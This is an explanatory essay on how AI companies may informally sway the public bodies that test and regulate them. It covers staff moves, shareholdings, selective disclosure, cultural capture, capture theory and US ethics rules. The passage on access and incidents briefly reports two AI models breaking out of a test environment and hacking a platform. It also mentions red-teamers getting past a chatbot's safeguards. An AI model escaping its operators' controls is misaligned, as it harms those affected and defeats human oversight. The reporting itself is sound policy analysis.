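# How AI companies keep informal influence over the public bodies that oversee them

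## The oversight bodies, the companies and what separation means

Since 2023 several governments have set up public organisations to examine the most capable AI models, and a few have given those organisations power over the companies that build them. An oversight body is any public organisation that tests, supervises or regulates AI developers, whether or not it has legal powers over them. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The two are formally separate, in that no developer appoints the head of an oversight body or votes on its decisions. Developers can still affect those decisions through staff who move between the two, advisers who keep private interests, control over access to the models, joint work on standards, and appeals to the politicians in charge of the body. Evidence of contact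 alone does not show how often this happens, because the same contact also gives the bodies knowledge they lack.

### The bodies and their powers

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused its mandate more on national security and foreign developments, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. In autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

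The centre tests AI companies' products and also argues for those companies abroad. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assesses foreign models. Its job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

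No statute sets out these duties. Transformer's July 2026 profile *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor the rest of the federal government have a legal obligation to listen to CAISI. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and a fair number do. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

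The centre has very little money for this work. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund adds half that amount each year, bringing the total to about $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million and 34 more posts, though *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $28 million. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would write the centre into law at $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs closer to $100 million, and IFP estimated $84 million by costing each task separately.

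The budget request sets a target of four published reports on frontier models in 2027 on present funding, or eight with the increase. But the administration later stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, in June 2026, Transformer reported. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The centre did, however, release a draft for public comment on 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

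The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no more legal power than CAISSI but far more money. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. It is a directorate of the science and technology ministry and has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer reports that its workforce is more than three times the size of CAISSI's, which suggests that CAISSI has a few dozen people.

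The UK government has backed UK AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. That cannot be one year's budget, because two other sources imply between $80 million and $90 million a year. Burke puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British annual figure, and Transformer puts the British funding at almost six times CAISI's $15 million.

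The British institute also seems to get more out of its voluntary arrangements. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It released findings six days after the announcement. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT 5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with none. Published credits are an imperfect measure, since CAISSI may report faults privately. But it is hard to attribute the gap to legal powers, because neither body has any.

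Developers are legally required to cooperate with the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can require documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. National authorities handle most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

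The Office first used these powers within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of information requests. One set, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers that reportedly included some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and notes that the Office titled them "simple" requests. A company may leave a simple request about an AI system unanswered, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. If the request concerns the model underneath the system, Article 91 lets the Commission insist on an answer.

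Staffing is the Office's weak point. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, puts the staff at about 145, with around 35 working on the most capable models, and the likely need at over 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives nearly the same number for the evaluation unit. A panel of 60 independent scientific experts supports the Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

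Two American states add binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a similar supervisory role to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### What ties governments to the developers

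The governments that run these bodies also buy from the companies and promote them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, opened a centre in San Francisco to promote exports of American AI. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) presents it as the main national gateway for such exports. The department has since widened the centre's job to include connecting AI companies with federal agencies that might buy from them. The department's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said it chose San Francisco to work closely with the top AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*.

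Infrastructure also ties developers to the federal government, which can speed up or hold back permits for the data centres and power they need. Through the Genesis Mission, 15 federal agencies and the national laboratories work with private companies to use AI for science. In Britain, UK AISI similarly has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models it tests.

Some developers also have something like the status of national champions, companies whose success a government treats as its own. The White House's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win, and lists exporting American chips, models and standards among the ways to win it.

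A government in this position has something to lose when its own testers find a serious fault in a leading model. That gives it a motive to be lenient, but doesn't show that it has been. The ties also give it leverage over the companies. In 2026 the same administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

### Three kinds of formal separation

Formal separation is a legal or organisational break between overseer and overseen. It can concern a person, an organisation or a function.

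A person can separate from a company by resigning, selling their shares, or recusing themselves, which means standing aside from a decision in which they have an interest. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. This was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and its value looked likely to reach $900 billion when The Indian Express reported the sale. Selling shares ends the financial interest, but it can't reasonably be expected to remove friendships, shared assumptions or the prospect of a later job, and it doesn't.

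Organisational separation means splitting an agency from the ministry that promotes the industry it oversees. Governments have done this in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation, but for CAISSI it is only a proposal. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could put it at odds with a centre whose priority is safety. The House bill would require a study of moving CAISSI out of NIST. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that some lawmakers have considered going further and placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State.

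Separation of a function moves one task, usually checking, from the company to an outsider. In September 2026 the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that commits them to several layers of control, including audits by an external firm. Trump called the standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), which means they are voluntary. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

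Most AI oversight bodies were never part of a developer, so there is no parent company to split them from. Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would change which officials supervise it but would probably leave its dealings with OpenAI or Google much as they are. These bodies are connected to the companies through people who have worked on both sides and tasks that both sides share, so the separation of persons and of functions matters most in AI.

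### Influence, capture and independence

Informal influence is an effect on an oversight body's decisions that does not come from a legal right to decide or a formal public procedure. If a developer's engineer phones a government tester to dispute a draft finding and the tester softens it, that is informal influence. A written comment on CAISSI's November draft doesn't count, because it is part of a formal procedure open to anyone during the comment period.

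Regulatory capture is a much stronger charge. It means that the industry steers the body away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. If the engineer on the telephone was right about the finding, the call improved the tester's report and was not capture. It is capture if a body gives up a useful test because the test delays product launches. Proving capture therefore requires showing that the company changed the outcome and that the change left the public worse off, which is often harder to show.

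The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees. Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded a non-profit research group, and then joined the US institute as head of AI safety, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His career is an example of this movement, but it is not by itself evidence of influence in either direction.

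De facto independence is how far a body decides for itself in practice, as opposed to what its statute says. Burke calls CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Why the bodies need the companies

An oversight body that avoided all contact with developers would escape their influence but learn very little. According to IFP, competition leads developers to keep much of what they know about their models secret. Policymakers seldom get briefings about these models because too few experts are available to give them, and those they get tend to be general and sanitised. Weeks after the release of Mythos, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still had no access to it.

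Testers need some things that only the companies have. To measure what a model could do if misused, evaluators want a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. NIST confirms that developers frequently provide such versions, but they can also refuse. UK AISI, despite its access, does not receive information about how developers train their top models.

The same goes for accidents. In October 2026 CAISSI and two other agencies published guidance that asks companies to report near misses and incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls. But sharing AI-specific details with CAISSI is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Legal powers help only if a body knows what to ask about. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei,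 who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

The oversight bodies also need the companies' people. Finding a model's faults takes skill. UK AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Many people who can do this work are employed by AI developers or could be, and governments cannot match the pay. The research posts in CAISSI's budget request have salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Rigid pay scales also slow hiring at the EU AI Office.

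Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the answer was to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That is a sensible response to the pay gap, but a body's best technical staff may then expect to be back on the job market within a few years. IFP favours more public money and a NIST foundation through which industry and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and partnerships at bodies such as CAISSI. The foundation would ease the shortage of expertise, though companies could end up funding the bodies that test them.

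## How a company can influence an oversight body it does not control

A company that cannot appoint or dismiss an official can still reward the official for treating it leniently. Economists have studied this since 1971, when George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Industries want things that only a state can grant: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on rival products, and price controls that stop firms from undercutting one another. Political parties need votes and money, which industries can supply.

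Stigler tested the idea on the limits that every American state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s. The railways were losing freight to trucks and had influenced some of these limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

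Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, although later writers nearly always connect the phrase with it. A retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket lists Stigler's "as a rule" among the article's weaknesses because it claims too much.

Stigler's theory fits AI testing only loosely, because CAISSI has no licences to give out and no prices to set. It can instead help a developer by missing a fault, or by finding one and keeping quiet about it. Stigler ended by advising that commissioners' rewards be unrelated to their services to the industry, but he didn't work out how large those rewards would have to be to keep commissioners honest.

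### When an official can keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) models a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't, so a low-cost firm can claim high costs and keep the difference. The agency investigates and sometimes learns the truth. It can prove what it has learned and cannot forge evidence, but it can hide a discovery by reporting that it found nothing.

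AI testing works in much the same way. A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards can demonstrate it to anyone, but if the tester says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the tester found anything.

Suppose that the official's silence is worth R to the firm, which will then spend up to R to get it. Much of that spending never reaches the official as a benefit. Bribes carry a risk of prosecution, a lavish dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host, and an official who cares about public service gets less pleasure from a favour. Laffont and Tirole put all this into one number, λ: to give the official one dollar of benefit, the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars. The most that the official can receive is therefore R/(1 + λ). Write k for 1/(1 + λ), the share of R that gets through, and s for what the official earns by reporting over and above what silence would earn. Honest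 reporting pays at least as well as silence when

s ≥ kR

In an invented example of this condition, a government tester finds a serious fault in a model shortly before its release, and a report would cost the developer $200 million in delays. If 1% of that sum can reach the tester as personal benefit, reporting has to be worth at least $2 million to the tester. If only 0.05% can, reporting has to be worth at least $100,000. At the research salaries in CAISSI's budget request, the higher figure is 12 to 14 years' pay and the lower one is less than a year's. The developer has the same amount at stake in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how easily it can turn money into something the tester wants.

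Companies rarely influence officials with cash. The other means Laffont and Tirole list are the hope of a later job, personal friendships, a company's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public, and help for the politicians who have power over it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a later job can even work better than a bribe, because everyone can see the company keeping its side of the deal. How much such benefits sway real officials would be very hard to measure, and for many officials the effect may be close to zero.

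The reward for reporting, s, is often small too. Government testers generally draw the same salary whether or not they find anything, so their reward comes from things like credit among colleagues or a better chance of promotion. Without such rewards, s would be zero, and any benefit from the company would be enough to keep a tester silent. The ban on publishing CAISSI's model assessments probably reduced the credit testers get, since fewer people now learn who found what.

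How much a company gains from an oversight body's silence depends on what the body can do with a finding. CAISI cannot block a release, so a company often gains little from its silence. A company gains much more from the silence of the EU AI Office, which can fine developers and restrict their models. A body with stronger powers is therefore a more attractive target and needs stronger safeguards around its staff.

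By contrast, a second tester makes CAISSI's silence worth less to the developer, and half as much if UK AISI has an even chance of finding and reporting the same fault. In the invented example, R drops from $200 million to $100 million, and the reward needed to keep CAISSI honest also halves. This works only if the two bodies test independently and at least one of them is willing to report.

In the model, Congress pays the agency for reporting and also shrinks R, the amount a low-cost firm gains by posing as a high-cost one. It does this by offering firms that appear to have high costs a contract that covers more of those costs, which gives them less reason to cut costs and leads to less effort and lower output. The threat of collusion therefore leaves the public worse off even though nobody takes a bribe in the model's solution. Laffont and Tirole describe attempts to buy officials as the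 tip of an iceberg, with the rules that exist to prevent them as the larger part. A lack of scandals may mean only that expensive precautions are working.

Laffont and Tirole found that pressure from a company's critics does not necessarily cancel out pressure from the company. In their model, environmentalists who suffer from a firm's pollution can, like the firm, reward the agency for withholding information about the firm's costs from Congress. If those costs are high, the environmentalists prefer that Congress not know, because it then orders less production. Congress has to reduce what both groups gain from the agency's silence, and the changes it makes leave a low-cost firm with a higher profit than it would have without the environmentalists. This result depends on Congress being unable to shut the firm down. Consumers, who want more production, gain nothing by bribing the agency,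 because it can only withhold information and they are better off when Congress has it.

Laffont and Tirole call their assumption of a public-spirited Congress an oversimplification. An administration that promotes AI companies may not want to hear about the fault, and then it will not reward anyone for reporting it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the book in which the two economists later developed their theory offers no empirical tests, and that its models have limited bearing on the kinds of capture that matter most for policy. The condition is best used as a checklist of three quantities that a government could try to change. It cannot show whether a particular official has kept quiet.

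### Influence without a bargain

The condition applies only to an official who knows something. An official who never learns of a fault has nothing to hide, so a bigger reward for reporting will make no difference. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's budget for investigation determines its chance of learning the truth. When the agency learns nothing, the low-cost firm keeps its whole advantage even though nobody has misbehaved.

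This problem gets worse as the subject gets more complex. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2014) examines it in the financial reforms that followed the crisis of 2007. Mark Calabria, writing about the same industry, explains that special interests have most influence when an issue is so complex that regulators depend on the industry to understand it. His first remedy is simplicity. That is easier to apply in banking, where governments wrote much of the complexity into the rules, than in AI. Even with short AI rules, a body still has to oversee models that few people outside the company understand.

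Suppose, in another invented case, that a developer runs ten tests for biological risk and gives an oversight body only the seven with reassuring results, all reported accurately. The body has three weeks and few staff, so it checks the seven tests, finds them sound, and relies on them in its report. The developer gets a favourable report and the staff avoid a great deal of work, though neither side offered the other anything. The same could happen without deliberate selection if the developer never ran the tests likely to give worrying results, and an overseer without its own laboratory would have no way to notice.

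Some evidence counts against the broader worry that companies dominate policy by supplying most of the technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what regulators know.

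Tran and colleagues counted references, most of which a regulator could look up itself, but a body that tests AI models depends on companies for unreleased models and unpublished results.

A company can also benefit when officials share its view of the world. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the financial crisis. He thought bribes and job offers did not fully explain it, because the industry had also persuaded regulators that deregulation was good for the public. He called this process cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people they consider to have higher social, economic or intellectual status, or people they know socially.

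All of these could affect a single video call. For example, a tester who used to work at OpenAI might discuss a worrying result with a friend and former colleague who built the system. The tester may accept the friend's explanation sooner than a stranger's. But the explanation may also be correct, and the friendship may be why the tester got a full answer instead of a one-sentence statement from the legal department.

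Laffont and Tirole also count friendship among the rewards a company can offer, but in their model the official knows the truth and withholds it in exchange. In Kwak's account, officials can report exactly what they believe and still help the company, because the relationship has affected what they believe. Rewards for reporting will not correct that, but a second opinion from someone without the same background might.

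Kwak acknowledges that regulators have political convictions of their own. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalls that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. A regulator who believed in free markets before meeting a banker will make the same decision as one who picked up the belief by socializing with bankers. Kwak (2016) concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions always have more possible causes than are needed to explain them and that nobody keeps convenient data on regulators' social lives.

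The difficulty is probably worse in AI, where many people at both the companies and the testing bodies joined because they already worried about the same risks. If a UK AISI researcher and an Anthropic researcher agree that a danger is serious, one may have persuaded the other, or both may have formed that view from reading the same papers ten years ago.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think observers diagnose capture far too readily. Their definition, which Kwak quotes in slightly shortened form, requires regulation to be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended that shift and acted to bring it about.

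It can be hard to tell whether a regulator's decision serves the public interest. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. While the case was under way, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Although the rule looks bad, Kwak notes that one can defend it on the ground that a bank can lend more cheaply if it doesn't have to follow fifty different sets of fee limits. He adds that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad policy, just as a failed gamble in American football may still have been the right play.

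Showing a shift in policy requires some idea of what the body would have done otherwise. The definition also requires a pattern, so a single lenient decision is not enough.

Intent and action can be just as hard to prove, even with a document that seems incriminating. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the industry captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter contains an interested party's prediction and no evidence of what the commission later did.

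Statistical studies often show only that a rule helped certain firms, then infer that those firms must have been behind it. Carpenter and Moss trace this habit to Stigler, whose study of truck weight limits is a fair example. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which is what one would expect if railways and truckers were fighting over the rules, but also if highway departments were worried about the road surface. Stigler himself gives the second explanation. The special limits near railway stations are stronger evidence of industry influence, because it's hard to think of a public purpose for them.

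A list of job moves is very weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry, and just over a year later took a senior post at a company the commission supervised. They agree that capture is plausible here, but the job move doesn't establish that the votes were bad for the public, that the commissioner would have voted differently without the prospect of a job, or that the company had already offered one when the commissioner voted. More cases of this kind would leave the same questions open. Comparing the commissioner's votes with earlier ones, or with those of colleagues who stayed, would provide better evidence.

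In their analogy, witnesses hear a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before someone murders the father. The police have good reason to investigate the son, but a court should not convict him on the argument alone. Similarly, job moves, private meetings and shareholdings are good reasons to investigate whether a company has influenced an oversight body, but they do not prove by themselves that it has.

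The standard for proving capture may be too demanding for some purposes. Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so an oversight body could be ineffective for years before anyone assembled the proof. The standard also requires intent, which excludes some of what Kwak describes, since a shared outlook can develop without any company planning it. He argues that a failure to prove capture should not end the inquiry. He also separates strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. It seems reasonable to demand full proof before accusing an official or a company, but much less proof before adopting a simple precaution such as a recusal rule.

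The order that stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments clearly changed policy. Whether it harmed the public is debatable, because published assessments let outsiders check a developer's claims but can also help attackers. To call the change capture, one would need evidence, beyond suspicion, that developers wanted it and helped bring it about.

### What two studies of AI policy found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, used a definition close to this one, with a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence as its cause. They reviewed the literature on capture, drew up a list of 15 mechanisms, and conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer and a former one, five people in academia and research, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, some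 of them in Britain and the EU. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. Wei and colleagues counted the answers by interview:

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
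| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
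| Procedural obstruction | Slow down official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Swamp officials with submissions | 1 |
| Private threats | Warn of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Channels of influence that require no deal with officials rank well above those that resemble buying influence. The interviewees disagreed about whether the revolving door already mattered, though some expected it to matter once governments had rules to enforce. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described for finance.

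Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the classic worry that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. A charge of capture requires some agreement on what the public interest is, which seems hard to reach because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

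These results are now mainly of historical interest. When the interviews took place, none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, and the American testing centre was only a few months old. Much of the discussion was about Congress rather than testing bodies. The sample was small, the researchers recruited partly through people they knew, and the counts record what experts considered important after reading a list. A mechanism that came up in 15 interviews isn't necessarily stronger than one that came up in four, because it may just be easier to see.

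In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted corporate tactics into 27 patterns under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts in the group had collected during their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The researchers ran searches that returned 24,629 results, kept only the Reuters articles, filtered the titles by keyword and then by hand, and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained. Two people labelled each article separately. The pairs chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles,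 some of the same patterns for 44, and none of the same for 35. Each pair then discussed its differences and dropped any labels it could not agree on.

The most common pattern was arguments about regulation, especially claims that it stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Evasion of the law was also common, including alleged breaches of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour law. The revolving door appeared 10 times, with six instances in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained none of the patterns.

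Birhane and colleagues describe the total on their laboratory's website as 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. Very few of these would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture without further evidence. A company does not change what a regulator does merely by breaking copyright law. Exaggerating what a product can do is another of the 27 patterns, and it may affect no official decision. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address whether any tactic affected regulation, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their counts do not support a claim that strong.

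The percentages are even less informative than the total. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected and 3% of the Reuters articles, while the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The same team applied the same basic scheme to both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from how the articles were selected. People who were already discussing capture had saved articles about it, and including more of those articles would make lobbying look more common regardless of how much takes place.

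The same caution applies to changes over time. The Reuters articles from around the British and South Korean summits contained about two patterns each, and those from around the French summit in early 2025 contained about three. Companies may have become more active, or reporters more interested in what they were doing. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in Reuters' reporting could have affected their findings.

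If the reporting is accurate, a count like this still establishes that a tactic occurs and gives investigators names, dates and decisions to follow up. In four of the ten revolving-door cases, for example, officials owned a stake in a company while in office, which anyone can check against disclosure forms and the officials' decisions. But news articles miss most quiet influence. A phone call that softens a draft finding won't be counted unless somebody tells a reporter.

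## Company staff who join the oversight body

A researcher who leaves an AI developer to work for an oversight body no longer receives the company's salary or has to follow its instructions, but may still own its shares, be bound by confidentiality obligations, have friends there, share its staff's assumptions about AI and hope to return. American ethics law is strict about the shares and restricts work involving the former employer for a year, but it barely addresses the other ties.

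Suppose a researcher named Ana spends five years at a private AI developer and then joins CAISSI to test frontier models. She owns $3 million of the developer's shares. She also holds unvested stock units, which would turn into another $1 million of shares if she stayed at the developer. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, her closest friend runs the team that built the developer's next model, and her old manager has told her she can come back whenever she likes.

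### Shares and stock options

Ana forfeits the unvested units, worth $1 million, when she resigns. Stock that an employee forfeits on leaving no longer creates a conflict of interest, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), so this tie ends.

Ana's $3 million stake in the developer is a bigger problem. If a critical CAISSI report lowered the developer's value by 1%, she would lose $30,000, a little over two months' pay at the research salaries in CAISSI's budget request. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company has to spend money to give an official a reason to stay silent. Ana already has one, even if the company doesn't know she is working on the report.

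Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter if they know that they, their spouse or their minor child has a financial interest in it. Participation includes giving advice and investigating, so an official who joins from an AI developer and still owns its shares cannot avoid the law by having a colleague sign the decision. The official can withdraw from matters affecting the developer, sell the shares, or ask the person who appointed them for a written waiver, which requires a finding that the stake is too small to be likely to affect their work.

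Small holdings of publicly traded shares can be exempt, but shares in a private company never are, whatever they are worth. Officials who have to sell generally get no more than 90 days. They can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into a diversified fund, but according to an older National Academies appendix, this does not help people who have no ready market for their stock. Staff of a private company often have to wait until the company arranges a sale, so the developer may have some control over when Ana becomes free to examine it.

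A company can also help a departing employee by letting their stock vest early. If the early vesting is worth more than $10,000 and is more than the company normally gives leavers, the recruit may have to stay out of cases involving the company for two years. Parting payments are an old concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* (2015) mentions large cash "rewards" to people about to regulate the firms that paid them.

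Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his Anthropic stake, which was the most important one to sell because the institute tests Anthropic's models. But he had written in the Financial Times in April 2023 that he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. Although most start-ups don't build frontier models, one that sells safety tools or relies on a developer's models could still gain or lose from the institute's findings.

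### The year after leaving

Once Ana has sold her shares, section 208 no longer keeps her from working on matters that involve her old company, but a separate regulation, section 2635.502, still can. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) explains that, for one year after resigning, someone in Ana's position should stay out of any matter in which the developer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. In one of the regulation's examples, an engineer leaves an electronics company for the Federal Aviation Administration and cuts every financial tie, but should still not help manage a contract on which that company is a subcontractor.

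Testing one developer's model very probably counts as such a matter, because other examples involve officials who test a contractor's avionics or jet engine. So if Ana resigns on 1 March, she stays out of tests on her old company's models until 1 March the following year. After that, she may test the model she helped build.

The regulation has gaps even during the year. Ana can test a rival's model, since her old company is not a party to that test. She can also help write general guidance on testing models, including her old company's. Similarly, a Labor Department employee may work on a safety bill that will cost their spouse's employer money, because the bill covers all employers of a certain size. If Ana still owned her shares, section 208 might keep her from working on guidance that affected only a handful of developers.

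Ana's agency can also let her take part before the year is up if the government's need for her outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. One factor is how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. That might be easy at a large agency, but CAISSI has a few dozen people, and perhaps only one or two of them would understand a particular system as well as Ana does. The more she knows about the company, the more likely the agency is to grant an exception.

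Federal employees must generally stay out of matters in which a recent former employer is a party for one year, unless an ethics official permits them to take part. Outsiders might never learn of that permission, because the official need not put it in writing unless the employee asks. By contrast, the public can request a copy of a waiver issued under section 208, the federal law on financial conflicts of interest. Under President Biden, political appointees had to sign a pledge that extended the one year to two. President Trump rescinded the pledge requirement in January 2025.

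### Friendship, silence and the way back

The regulation does not automatically apply to Ana's friendship, but it may still apply. In one example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee could reasonably conclude that they should step aside. No one-year limit applies, so the friendship could matter long after Ana's former job no longer does. In practice, though, somebody has to raise it, and officials will rarely know as much about Ana's friends as she does. Having twenty friendly former colleagues would probably not trigger the regulation.

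Her manager's invitation is also hard to classify under Section 208, which applies once an official is negotiating with a prospective employer or has an arrangement for a future job. A signed promise of a job is an arrangement, but a remark at a leaving party probably isn't, even if both people mean it.

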